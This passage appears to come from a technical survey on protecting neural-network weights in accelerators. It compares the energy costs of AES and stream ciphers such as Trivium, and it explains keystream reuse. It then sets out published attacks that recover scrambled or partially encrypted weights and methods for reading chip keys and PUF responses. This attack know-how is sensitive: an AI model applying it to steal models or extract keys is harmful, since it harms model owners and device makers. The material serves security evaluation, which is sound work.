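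*In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) makes the usual objection to AES, that a separate engine adds a lot of delay, area and energy to a small device. How much it adds depends on the engine. *In-Memory Computing Architecture for Efficient Hardware Security* (2024) compares its design with a small conventional engine that takes 336 cycles and 6.6 nanojoules for 16 bytes, or 52 picojoules per bit. *Efficient and Lightweight In-memory Computing Architecture for Hardware Security* (2022) reports 7 picojoules per bit for AES inside a memory array, which it describes as 86.3% less than a conventional chip. The pipelined engine that Xuan and colleagues list uses about 1.3 picojoules per bit, a fortieth of what the small engine uses. A new scheme can therefore seem to save a lot of energy just because its designers compared it with an inefficient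 AES engine.

A stream cipher can do better still. Banik, Mikhalev and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Low Energy Stream Ciphers*, simulated several ciphers in a 90-nanometre chip process and found that Trivium used the least energy on long runs of data. Trivium keeps 288 bits in three registers. At each step the bits in each register move along one place, and a new bit enters, which the circuit calculates from five old ones:

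new bit = *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ (*c* AND *d*) ⊕ *e*

The AND prevents the shortcut that breaks a linear shift register. The circuit for one step is tiny, and most of the power goes to the registers that hold the 288 bits. Designers can therefore "unroll" the cipher by adding copies of the circuit, so that it takes many steps in each clock cycle. Going from 1 step per cycle to 160 raised the power from 76 to 248 microwatts, but the cipher produced 160 times as many bits, so the energy per bit fell from about 8 picojoules to 0.16. Beyond 160 steps per cycle, the energy per bit rose again, because signals pass through more gates in a row and switch back and forth before they settle.

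The table applies these figures to the example model, which needs 35 GB of keystream per second at 10 tokens per second. The AES figures come from the three designs above, and the others from simulations by Banik and colleagues.

| Cipher circuit | Key length | Gates per circuit | Picojoules per bit | Power at 35 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, small conventional engine | 128 bits | — | 52 | 14 W |
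| AES, in memory | 128 bits | — | 7.0 | 2.0 W |
| AES, pipelined | 128 bits | 79,000 | 1.3 | 0.36 W |
| PRESENT, a lightweight block cipher | 80 or 128 bits | 1,968 | 2.4 | 0.68 W |
| Midori64, a low-energy block cipher | 128 bits | 2,017 | 1.4 | 0.40 W |
| Trivium, 160 steps per cycle | 80 bits | 5,409 | 0.16 | 0.04 W |
| Kreyvium, 128 steps per cycle | 128 bits | 5,050 | 0.18 | 0.05 W |

The ratios are rough because the circuits come from different simulations and chip processes. Newer processes use less energy, so a modern version of Trivium would probably need less than the table shows. However, *Perfect Trees* points out that such figures leave out some of the energy a real chip uses, such as the energy needed to distribute the clock signal.

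Kreyvium is the most useful comparison for protecting weights. It extends Trivium to a 128-bit key and uses about a seventh of the energy of pipelined AES. If its circuits could run at 1 GHz, three of them would keep up with the example model and take about 15,000 gates, versus 236,000 for three AES engines. In a phone accelerator with a 5 W budget, switching from AES to Kreyvium would free about 6% of that budget. If the chip also computed authentication tags with the GHASH units described earlier, the switch would cut total security power from 0.54 W to about 0.23 W.

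So the Trusted Inference Engine paper is right that a chip can protect its weights with much less power than AES needs, but a published stream cipher provides that saving with or without a PUF.

#### What the cheaper ciphers give up

Trivium's 80-bit key is short by current standards. A million machines that each tried a trillion keys per second could try all 2⁸⁰ keys in two weeks, but would need about 10 trillion years for a 128-bit key. Caforio and colleagues designed two Trivium variants that use roughly 15% and 25% less energy, but both keep the 80-bit security level, and the one that uses less energy has only a small security margin. Their Triad-LE offers 112 bits. Midori64 is easy to attack when its key belongs to a certain class. AES has been studied far more than any of these ciphers, and a model's owner may reasonably think that worth 0.3 W.

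Stream ciphers are also less efficient on short pieces of data. Before Trivium produces any keystream, it must run 1,152 steps to mix the key into its registers. Caforio and colleagues calculate that, at 128 steps per cycle, the mixing takes 9 cycles and the next 12,800 bits take 100. Midori64 would take 1,600 cycles for the same data. If the accelerator restarted the cipher for every 64-byte memory block, the mixing would take longer than producing the keystream. By Banik and colleagues' formula, the energy would rise from 0.16 to 0.58 picojoules per bit, which is still less than half the figure for AES. An accelerator that reads weights in a fixed order can go much longer between restarts.

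How engineers build the circuit can matter more than which cipher they choose. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) uses ciphers for logic locking, a technique that makes a chip work correctly only with the right key. In one of its test circuits, the Trivium version takes up 5 times the area of the AES version and uses 26 times the power. Signals also take about 5 times as long to pass through it, so the Trivium version probably unrolls a very large number of steps into each clock cycle, well past the point where unrolling saves energy.

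### What happens when a keystream repeats

A stream cipher is only secure if each part of the keystream encrypts one piece of data. A small example shows why. It uses hexadecimal notation, in which "0x" introduces a number and each digit stands for four bits. Two 8-bit weights, 23 and 25, are 0x17 and 0x19. Suppose the chip's owner encrypts both with the keystream byte 0xA5:

| | First weight | Second weight | XOR of the two |
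|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0x17 | 0x19 | 0x0E |
| Keystream | 0xA5 | 0xA5 | 0x00 |
| Stored in memory | 0xB2 | 0xBC | 0x0E |

The attacker reads 0xB2 and 0xBC from the memory chip and XORs them. The keystream cancels out, leaving 0x0E, the XOR of the two original weights. If the attacker knows that the first weight is 0x17, XORing it with 0x0E gives the second, 0x19. XORing 0x17 with 0xB2 also gives the keystream byte, 0xA5, so the attacker can decrypt anything else the owner encrypted with that byte, without finding the key or breaking the generator.

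Model updates could easily cause keystream reuse. If the generator always starts from the same PUF seed, it produces the same keystream, so the old and new versions of a weight at the same address are masked with the same bits. An attacker who copied the memory before the update can XOR the old contents with the new.

The result is easier to interpret when a model is based on a public one. Many companies download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purpose. *ZipLLM* (2025) reports that most weights barely change during fine-tuning, and saves storage by XORing each fine-tuned model with its base and compressing the output. *BitDelta* (2024) reduces the change to a single bit per weight. An attacker who has the public base therefore has a good guess at every weight.

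In the example, suppose the public base has the value 23 at this position and both private versions are within two steps of it. There are 25 possible pairs of old and new weights, but only four XOR to 0x0E: 22 and 24, 23 and 25, and the same pairs reversed. The attacker therefore learns that the update changed the weight by exactly two steps. If the owner had first shipped the public model and replaced it later, the attacker would know every old weight and could decrypt the new model completely.

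*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows a related problem in software that protects language models on other people's devices. Some systems are vulnerable because, to save time, they prepare a fixed set of secrets in advance and reuse them.

#### Nonces and fresh keys

The standard solution is a nonce, a number used only once with a given key. The generator takes both the nonce and the key, and a different nonce gives an entirely different keystream, as *Nonce Disrespecting Adversaries* (2016) explains. For stored weights, the owner could use the model's version number. The nonce doesn't have to be secret, so it can be stored in flash beside the ciphertext. The accelerators described earlier use a constant in place of a counter, and that constant serves as a nonce as long as it changes with each version of the model.

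*Using AES Counter Mode With IPsec ESP* (Housley, 2004), an internet standard for encrypting network traffic, calls any reuse of the per-message number with the same nonce and key "catastrophic". It warns against using AES counter mode with keys that never change, because a device would need "extraordinary measures" to avoid reusing a number after losing power. A PUF key is this kind of key, since the chip rebuilds the same one at every start.

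Keystream reuse is a greater danger for intermediate results than for weights. The owner encrypts the weights once for each version, usually on a server that can keep a record of the nonces. The accelerator encrypts new intermediate results continually. If its counter reset to zero after a restart, it would encrypt new data with the old keystream. The chip can avoid this by deriving a temporary key from its PUF secret and a fresh random number at each start. It can also derive a separate key for the weights, so that the two kinds of data never share a keystream.

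*Nonce Disrespecting Adversaries* shows that repeating a nonce in GCM, which combines counter mode with GHASH tags, can also let an attacker forge data that pass the tag check.

### Changing weights without the key

Even if the keystream never repeats, an attacker can still flip chosen bits of a weight, and one who knows the weight can set it to any value. For example, if the weight 0x17 is stored as 0xB2, the attacker can XOR the two and write back the result, 0xA5, which the chip decrypts to 0x00. Housley describes this kind of forgery as trivial in counter mode, and it works against any cipher that only XORs a keystream with the data. It could help someone steal a model that shares some layers with a public one. The attacker could rewrite the known layers to pass chosen values to a secret layer, then work out that layer's weights from the device's outputs.

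The chip therefore needs authentication tags, and any comparison with AES should include their overhead. Ascon, which the US standards agency NIST selected as its lightweight cryptography standard, produces both the ciphertext and the tag. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure processing inside memory, uses it instead of AES-XTS for this reason. Ascon keeps 320 bits of state and mixes them in rounds that use only XOR, AND, NOT and rotations. Its faster variant, Ascon-128a, processes long messages about 1.5 times as fast as the basic version because it runs eight rounds for every 16 bytes instead of six for every 8 bytes.

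Ascon mixes each piece of data into its state before processing the next, so unlike AES in counter mode, it can't prepare a whole keystream while the accelerator waits for memory. It also runs 12 rounds at the start of each message and 12 at the end. These make up 24 of Ascon-128a's 56 rounds for a 64-byte memory block, but only about 1% for a 4 KB block.

The smallest versions of Ascon are too slow for an accelerator. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (2023) lists one with 3,750 gates that processes 14 megabits per second. The example model would need 20,000 of these circuits, or 75 million gates in total. As with AES, a designer who wants to save power has to choose a circuit built for high throughput, even though it takes more area than the smallest one.

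## Does scrambling the weights, or encrypting only some of them, keep them secret?

A good stream cipher hides every bit of every weight. To reduce the overhead, several groups have instead encrypted only the most important weights, or left the values readable and hidden their order or signs. A model protected this way gives useless answers if a thief simply copies and runs it, but a thief who studies it first can often get a working network. Some of the schemes that have not been broken have also not been seriously attacked.

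The number of possible keys and the network's accuracy without the right key don't measure secrecy, though designers usually cite both as evidence of security. A huge number of keys only rules out trying them all, and a network that performs badly may need only small repairs to perform well.

### Encrypting a few influential weights

In-memory computing gives designers the strongest reason to encrypt less. Many of these designs use memory cells that keep their contents without power but typically wear out after a million to ten billion writes. If VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, were fully encrypted, the chip would have to rewrite every weight to decrypt the model before starting work, and again to protect it afterwards.

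Cai, Chen and colleagues, in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, therefore alter as few weights as they can. They borrow the idea from adversarial images and apply it to the weights instead of the pixels:

1. The owner runs a set of test images through the network and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error grows as each weight changes.
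2. In each layer, the owner picks the few weights with the largest gradients.
3. The owner adds a fixed amount, such as 0.1, to each of these weights or subtracts it, whichever makes the error worse.

The list of positions and directions is the key, which the chip uses to reverse the changes and restore the weights. In ResNet-101, another image classifier, altering 20 weights per layer cut the accuracy from 77.4% to 0.14%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 classes.

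The chip restores each layer just before using it and alters it again afterwards, so only one layer is readable at a time. The first layer has about ten altered weights, which take 1 to 4 microseconds to restore. Every inference writes to the same few cells twice, which wears them out. In a camera that classifies 30 frames per second, a cell that survives a million writes would fail in under five hours, while one that survives ten billion would last about five years. Cai and colleagues suggest using the method in devices that run their network only occasionally, or spreading the writes across the memory.

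Cai and colleagues argue that a thief can't tell which weights the owner altered. With changes of 0.1, the altered weights stay within the normal range. They also repeated the gradient calculation on the altered ResNet-101, as a thief might. On average, the 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included only 14.3% of the altered ones, though the figure for VGG-16 was 40.8%.

However, the owner has changed only about 2,000 of more than 40 million weights, and a thief may have a better way to find them. If the owner fine-tuned the model from a public one, the thief can compare the two, and a change of 0.1 should stand out because fine-tuning usually makes much smaller ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used this kind of comparison on BERT after removing several other layers of scrambling,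 and found 99.2% of the altered weights with hardly any false alarms. They also restored models protected by NNSplitter, which changes about 0.002% of a model's weights, almost to full accuracy. Cai's test for concealment doesn't cover this attack, although these results don't prove that Cai's method would fail in the same way.

An attacker who only wants to fool the network can also use the altered weights, though they work less well than the true ones. Cai and colleagues made adversarial images with the altered ResNet-101 and tested them on the original, whose accuracy fell from 77.4% to 60.5%. Images made with the true weights cut it to 24.4%.

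#### How much is enough?

Other designs encrypt a much larger share of the weights. The main threat to them is a retraining attack, in which the thief keeps the readable weights, fills in values for the encrypted ones, and continues training on whatever labelled data are available.

Che and Wang tested partial encryption on VGG-16, using a scheme by Zuo and colleagues that encrypts the most important parts of each layer. They assumed an attacker with 5,000 images, a tenth of the original training set, who expanded them to 45,000 by making altered copies. With 20% of the weights encrypted, the attacker could retrain the network to over 85% accuracy. When more than half were encrypted, having the remaining weights was no more useful to the attacker than having a fully encrypted model.

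That threshold applies to one network, one collection of images and one way of retraining. Zuo and colleagues had put the threshold at 40%. A thief with more data or a better training method might succeed even with a higher percentage of the weights encrypted, so an owner who encrypts just enough to defeat today's test has no safety margin. Encrypting half the weights also saves at most half the cipher's energy, which is less than the owner could save by switching from AES to an efficient stream cipher.

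### Hiding the order

DNNCloak, Che and Wang's own design, leaves most weight values readable. It shuffles the weights within each filter and encrypts only a record of their original order. The nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter can be arranged in 362,880 orders, and a network has thousands of filters. In the retraining test, the shuffled network helped the thief no more than a fully encrypted one.

The record for a 3 × 3 filter takes up to 45 bits: 9 to mark which weights are close to zero and 36 to give the original positions. Che and Wang store each weight in 8 bytes, so the record adds only about 8% to the filter. If the weights were compressed to 4 bits each, the filter would take up only 36 bits. The record could then be longer than the filter, and encrypting the weights would be simpler.

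Memory accesses in DNNCloak took 54% as long as in a fully encrypted version, but the encrypted version was 59% slower than an unprotected one. The counter-mode designs described earlier have much smaller slowdowns. DNNCloak also gained speed by dropping the smallest 40% of the weights, which an encrypted design could do too.

The retraining test also doesn't show that a thief can't work out the order. Anyone who can read a filter knows all its larger values. If the model was derived from a public model, the thief could try pairing each value with the closest value in the corresponding public filter.

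In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) swap larger pieces, either whole filters or rows and columns within them. The owner publishes a list of pairs, and each bit of a secret key determines whether to swap one pair. Swapping two filters sends their outputs to the wrong places in the next layer, so the errors grow as they pass through the network.

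Their results show that a longer key does not necessarily protect the weights better. With a 64-bit key that swapped only rows or columns, three image classifiers lost at most about 2% of their accuracy, so a thief could use the scrambled weights without the key. A 32-bit key that swapped whole filters cut accuracy by between 17 and 62 percentage points.

Goldstein and colleagues also tried to find the key themselves, starting with a random 128-bit key, flipping one bit at a time and keeping each change that raised the accuracy. Their preferred scheme uses 20 bits for filters and 108 for rows, so that a thief sees a believable mix of answers and doesn't realise that the model is locked. ResNet-18 initially lost 31 points of accuracy under this scheme, but after 1,000 attempts the search had reduced the loss to 8.8%. A genetic algorithm, which combines the best keys found so far, brought AlexNet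 to within 4% of its original accuracy. Swapping only filters resisted the search better, partly because one filter can take part in several swaps, so the effect of one key bit depends on others.

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that such searches don't find the key, and noted that a real thief would have far fewer labelled images than they used. But the key is only one way for a thief to get a working model, and the team didn't test whether retraining could close the remaining gap.

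#### Networks trained with a key

Goldstein and colleagues describe another approach, by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, in which a secret key locks randomly chosen neurons during training. The weights therefore never exist in unscrambled form, and the trained network works properly only when the hardware supplies the same key.

Goldstein and colleagues object that the owner must retrain the network for each user's key. The owner could avoid this by training with one key and wrapping it separately for each device, as with an ordinary model key. They also object that the wrong key gives a strange mix of answers, from which a thief can tell that the network is locked. More importantly, the weights are still readable, so a thief can try to improve the accuracy by searching for the key or retraining.

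### A 256-bit key and a seven-minute search

The clearest failure is a PUF-based scheme from Rajendran and colleagues for protecting binary neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, on in-memory computing chips. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme and how it was broken.

The network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. It has three layers of 512 neurons each, followed by ten outputs. Each column of a layer's weight table holds one neuron's weights, and the 512 columns are grouped into 256 neighbouring pairs. The PUF supplies 256 bits, one for each pair. If a pair's bit is 1, the owner swaps the two columns, along with the numbers that set the two neurons' thresholds. The next layer then applies to each neuron's signal the weights meant for the other's.

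Without the key, accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96%. With a separate key for each layer, a brute-force search would have to cover 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations, far more than for AES.

Basak and colleagues didn't need to try every key, because each key bit affects only its own pair of columns. A nearly correct key therefore gives a nearly correct network, and each correct bit tends to improve the accuracy a little. With AES, a key that is wrong in one bit produces noise, so a thief can't tell a nearly correct key from a random one.

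Their attacker has read the scrambled weights out of the chip, knows the architecture and has 5,000 labelled images, but knows nothing about the PUF. The search starts with a key of 256 zeros. For the first bit, the attacker measures the network's accuracy with a 0 and with a 1 and keeps the better value, then moves on to the next bit. One pass takes 512 accuracy tests. Basak and colleagues also tried guessing several bits together, which helps when the effect of one swap depends on its neighbours:

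| Bits guessed together | Accuracy tests | Key bits recovered | Accuracy afterwards | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 85.1% | 93.5% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,024 | 85.6% | 93.6% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 8,192 | 87.0% | 93.9% | 59 minutes |

The first two rows are averages over 100 keys, and the last is an average over ten. Scrambling reduced the accuracy of Basak and colleagues' copy of the network from 96.45% to about 58%. A scrambled network does much better than the 10% expected from guessing because an all-zero key is already right about half the time.

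The fastest search still got about 38 of the 256 bits wrong, but those errors lowered accuracy by only three points. The search is most likely to miss a bit when swapping its pair makes little difference, so a thief doesn't need most of the missed bits.

For comparison, Basak and colleagues trained a new binary network on the same 5,000 images, and it reached only 59%. That seems a weak baseline, because ordinary classifiers can exceed 90% with 5,000 MNIST images. A thief who wanted a digit classifier could therefore train one instead of stealing it. The attack matters because it would be useful against networks that are harder to replace.

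The experiment was also easier than an attack on the full scheme because Basak and colleagues, who simulated the PUF with random bits, used the same key for all three layers. Each guess corrected or scrambled three layers at once, which probably made its effect on accuracy easier to see. With three separate keys, one pass would take 1,536 tests instead of 512, which is still trivial, but the attacker would have to judge each guess while the other layers were scrambled. The result shows that having 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys doesn't make the scheme secure, but it doesn't show how well the attack works against three independent keys.

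### Flipping signs as well

The original scheme had a second version, which flips the signs of whole columns instead of swapping them, but Basak and colleagues left it for future work. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, October 2025) proposed combining column swaps with sign flips.

Their chip never has to restore the weights. Suppose the owner flips the sign of every weight that multiplies a particular input. The chip flips that input as well, and the product stays the same:

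(−*x*) × (−*w*) = *x* × *w*

Similarly, if the owner reorders the rows of weights, the chip reorders the inputs to match. It corrects the outputs for changes to the columns. This takes only simple selection and XOR circuits, which the designers estimate add less than 1% to power consumption.

The paper tests three combinations of swaps and flips along the rows and columns. With all three layers protected, accuracy without the key was between 9.7% and 10.5%, no better than guessing among ten digits. The version that changes only rows can use a key of up to 2,712 bits. The paper describes the method as a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Its theorem shows that the right key gives the right answers and that different keys give different stored models, but not that the key is hard to find. The paper tests no attacks.

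Basak's search might not work on this version. When the network is at 10% accuracy, correcting one sign among hundreds may have no measurable effect, so the search would have nothing to guide it. Low accuracy without the key does make one kind of attack harder here.

An attacker could also hold the stored weights fixed and use the usual methods for training binary networks to learn only which rows to flip or swap. The three protected layers contain about 926,000 weights, but the only unknowns are these choices, which amount to up to 2,712 bits. Learning them is a far smaller problem than training the network from scratch. Neither group tried this attack, so the security of the combined scheme remains an open question.

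### Scrambled weights on an untrusted accelerator

The most thorough attacks on scrambling come from work on language models, in a slightly different setting. Many phones and computers have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the main processor that even the operating system can't read. A TEE is too slow to run a whole language model, so some systems scramble the weights inside the TEE and send them to an ordinary graphics processor or NPU for the multiplications. The TEE then corrects the results.

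The device's owner can watch everything the accelerator does, so only the scrambling protects the weights. The scrambling also has to be simple, because using the accelerator saves the TEE no work if the correction takes as much work as the multiplication. Designers have therefore mostly reordered the columns of each weight table, multiplied the columns by secret numbers, or added a simple pattern to the table.

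#### ArrowMatch

*Game of Arrows* (2025) found a weakness in five of these schemes. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues explain the attack, called ArrowMatch, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). It treats each column of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes only its length, and reordering the columns changes neither length nor direction. Fine-tuning a public model also barely changes most directions.

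Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3). Fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 4), and the scrambling doubles it to (6.2, 8) and moves it to another position. The attacker measures the cosine of the angle between this column and each public one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine is 0.9999 for the first public column and 0.02 for the second, so the scrambled column clearly matches the first. Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes accidental matches very unlikely. After matching all the columns, the attacker adjusts their lengths by training on a small set of answers from the device.

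#### ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow before reordering them:

stored column = *p* × *w* + *q* × *v*

Here *w* is the original column, *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ for each column, and *v* is a secret direction shared by all the columns. The TEE can correct the result with little computation because it needs to multiply the inputs by only one extra column, *v*. Against this obfuscation, ArrowMatch did about as well as an attacker who couldn't see the weights.

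ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much of lattice cryptography depends. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A security proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors, but the designers instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem. The numbers in those equations also lack the random distributions that learning with errors requires.

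#### ArrowRevelio

A faulty proof doesn't make a scheme breakable, so Liu and colleagues looked for an attack. Their method, ArrowRevelio, exploits the shared direction:

1. The attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the strongest patterns in a table of numbers. Because every column contains some multiple of *v*, the strongest pattern lies almost exactly along *v*.
2. The attacker removes that direction from both the scrambled columns and the public ones.
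3. What remains of each column still points nearly the same way as in the public model, so the attacker can match the columns by angle, as in ArrowMatch.
4. For each matched pair, the attacker estimates the column's scale and how much of *v* it contains, then reverses the scrambling.

The attack needs only the public model and one copy of the scrambled weights, with no queries to the device. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of models and tasks, including image generators, and matched at least 99.92% of the columns in each. The recovered classifiers' accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'. The attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds.

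ArrowCloak could use more than one shared direction, but that would give the TEE more work. The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for BERT on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would agree with the original about half the time.

| Shared directions | Recovered model agrees with original | Correction work, as a share of doing the multiplications in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
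| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

By the time the defence works, it has used up all the savings that justified handing over the weights.

The attack depends on having the public model that the protected model was fine-tuned from. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a GPT-2 that someone else had trained separately, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the result was barely better than guessing. A company that trains its model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version is therefore much less exposed to this attack than one that fine-tunes a public model.

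### When new keys help the attacker

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak and NNSplitter, follows a single formula:

stored weights = (*W* + *S* + *L*) × *D* × *Π*

*W* is the table of original weights. *S* changes a few scattered entries, *L* adds multiples of a few shared directions, *D* rescales the columns and *Π* reorders them. Combining these steps in any order, or repeating them a few times, gives another formula of the same form, so rearranging them doesn't protect against an attack on the general formula.

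The attack, Collapse, uses several copies of the same weights scrambled with different keys. The attacker first matches columns across the copies by taking a group of columns from each of two copies and counting the independent directions in the combined set. The count is lowest when both groups come from the same original columns. With four matched copies, the attacker can separate the shared directions in *L* from the weights. The attacker then compares the result with the public model to restore the column order and find the entries that *S* changed. The last step is training on less than 1% of the original amount of data.

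Zhou and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and tasks, with up to 1.5 billion weights. Training the public model on the same small amount of data gave an average accuracy of 62.5%. Models recovered by Collapse averaged between 90.0% and 90.6%, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the original weights. Training directly from the scrambled weights gave lower accuracy than starting from the public model, so the scrambling defeats simple retraining.

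Several of the schemes change their keys regularly. This can help the attacker, even though it is normally good practice, because each new key produces another masked copy of the same weights. Only the masks differ between copies, so an attacker can compare the copies to separate the masks from the weights. A secure cipher doesn't have this problem, since any number of ciphertexts under fresh keys still look random. Keeping one key forever isn't a solution either, since ArrowRevelio broke ArrowCloak with a single copy.

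Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger scheme that mixes pairs of columns and pairs of rows, so that no stored column has the same direction as an original one. It ran about as fast as ArrowCloak and brought Collapse down to 62.2% on average, the level of the public model. However, they claim no general guarantee. They tested the scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, and ArrowCloak had also stopped the attack it was designed to stop.

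### If the accelerator is trusted

An untrusted accelerator has to calculate with the scrambled weights, so these schemes could only use scrambling that can be undone after multiplication. That restriction weakened them, and it rules out XOR with a keystream. A trusted accelerator that restores the weights before multiplying can use a proper cipher, which leaves no directions for an attacker to match.

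If the designer still chooses to reorder or rescale the weights to save power, most of the attacks still apply. Someone who copies the DRAM gets the same kind of scrambled table that the untrusted accelerator receives. Trusted hardware can hide the inputs and results of each multiplication by encrypting what it writes to memory, but ArrowRevelio needs only the scrambled table from the device.

A PUF could supply the extra copies that Collapse needs. Each chip has its own secret, so four phones running the same model would hold four differently scrambled versions of the same weights. An attacker could buy the phones and compare their memories without waiting for anyone to change a key. The per-chip secret that makes a PUF attractive for binding a model to one device would then help the attacker, unless a secure cipher used that secret.

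In-memory computing chips more closely resemble the untrusted accelerator, because they also have to calculate with the weights as stored. Column swaps and sign flips are special cases of Zhou's formula, because a swap reorders the columns and a flip multiplies a column by −1. The digit-reading network was not derived from a public model that an attacker could compare it with, but a larger network fine-tuned from a public model would be. Rajendran's combination of row flips and column swaps changes both the rows and the columns, so the formula doesn't cover it and an attacker would need a modified method.

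### The case for scrambling

One argument for these schemes is that they add little overhead. Rajendran's circuits add less than 1% to the chip's power, and Goldstein and colleagues argue that existing NPUs could do their swaps in the units that already unpack and reorder weights. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model and can easily give each customer a different key.

Scrambling also stops casual copying. Someone who moves a model file to another device, or dumps a memory chip and runs what it contains, gets a network that doesn't work. The attacks described here require some skill and knowledge of the architecture, and usually either labelled data or the right public model. Scrambling may be enough for an owner whose main worry is a competitor loading its files onto cheaper hardware. Goldstein and colleagues treat swapping as an extra layer on top of encrypted delivery and encrypted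 memory.

The barrier protects the owner only until one capable person gets past it. Basak and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues have both published their attack code, which makes the next attempt easier. A thief who recovers the weights can also share them unscrambled, and anyone who receives them can run the model on any hardware.

The power saving is also small for weights in external memory, because an efficient stream cipher already uses very little power. Scrambling is easier to justify for in-memory computing, where decrypting the weights means rewriting the cells that hold them.

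## What protects the weights when the attacker can measure or open the chip?

Memory encryption assumes that the attacker can't see inside the accelerator. If the attacker can, no cheap scheme protects the weights completely. A PUF stops an attacker from reading a stored key while the device is off, but the chip must still restore the key and the weights to run the network. Enclosures that detect drilling protect a running chip better, as do circuits that split every value into random shares, but both cost far more than memory encryption.

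### The argument for PUFs against probing

The argument rests on three claims:

1. The chip stores no key while the power is off.
2. While the power is on, the key exists only briefly.
3. Opening the chip changes the PUF and so destroys the key.

Published experiments support the claim about chips that are switched off, but for ordinary SRAM PUFs they contradict the claim about tampering. The claim that the key exists only briefly doesn't fit an accelerator, which needs its key for as long as it decrypts weights.

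#### When the power is off

Attackers can read keys that a chip stores permanently. In *RP2350HackingChallenge* (2025), the security company IOActive describes reading the antifuse memory of a microcontroller. An antifuse stores a bit as a tiny connection that the manufacturer either makes or leaves open. The method uses standard equipment for diagnosing faulty chips, such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and images very small structures. One university rents out its instrument, with staff, for $365 an hour, or about $2,900 for an eight-hour day. IOActive expects an attacker to buy several chips in case one breaks, and thinks similar methods would work on other antifuse memories.

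Some chips keep their key in a small SRAM with its own battery. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* reports reading such a key from a switched-off FPGA by scanning the back of the chip with a laser. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need less than seven hours to find where the chip keeps the key. The FPGA's active defences could not respond because they had no power.

A PUF stores no key, so the attacker would have to measure the transistors of a switched-off chip precisely enough to predict how its cells will start. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) calls this infeasible with current techniques and treats that infeasibility as crucial to the security of PUFs. Better instruments could make it feasible. The attacker also wouldn't need to predict every cell correctly, because the helper data would correct a small share of errors.

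The chip must also leave no recoverable copy of the key in its memory. Lee and colleagues describe two kinds of attack on general-purpose processors. Some read data that on-chip SRAM had kept after the rest of the chip lost power, and others recovered a secret from the lasting imprint it had left on the memory cells. When they wrote, nobody had demonstrated either attack on a neural-network accelerator, but accelerators use the same kind of memory.

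#### When the power is on

At startup, the PUF response sits in SRAM as ordinary digital data. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues studied how to read it by heating the transistors with a laser, which produces small voltages that depend on the stored bits. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, reproduces an image of a microcontroller's SRAM made this way. The individual cells are too small to make out, but their contents are visible, so an attacker can recover the full response. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) reports reading a microcontroller's SRAM with a cheaper setup built from commercially available parts.

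The chip can limit this exposure by overwriting the response as soon as it has derived the key. Many designs already do this because they reuse the memory for other data. However, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann found in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* that overwriting the response with a known pattern creates another weakness. SRAM cells take up to about two milliseconds to lose their data, and some lose it sooner than others, so after a very short power cut the chip reads a mixture of the known pattern and its true PUF response. An attacker can work out the response a few cells at a time by comparing the device's behaviour after cuts of different lengths.

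Oren and colleagues tested this on two 65-nanometre chips with a pulse generator and other common laboratory equipment, without opening either chip. With their equipment, up to 4.85% of the cells could change between measurements. In a 64-cell PUF, that is about three cells, which leaves about 44,000 combinations to check at each step. Up to 87 cells could change in the 1,792-cell PUF from the earlier example, giving far too many combinations for a simple search. The attack therefore mainly threatens small PUFs, unless the attacker has more precise equipment. Overwriting the response with random data should prevent the attack, because the attacker would no longer know the starting pattern.

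Erasing the PUF response doesn't erase the key derived from it. A device that uses its key only to unlock software at startup can then erase the key, but an accelerator has to keep its key because it decrypts the weights again for every token.

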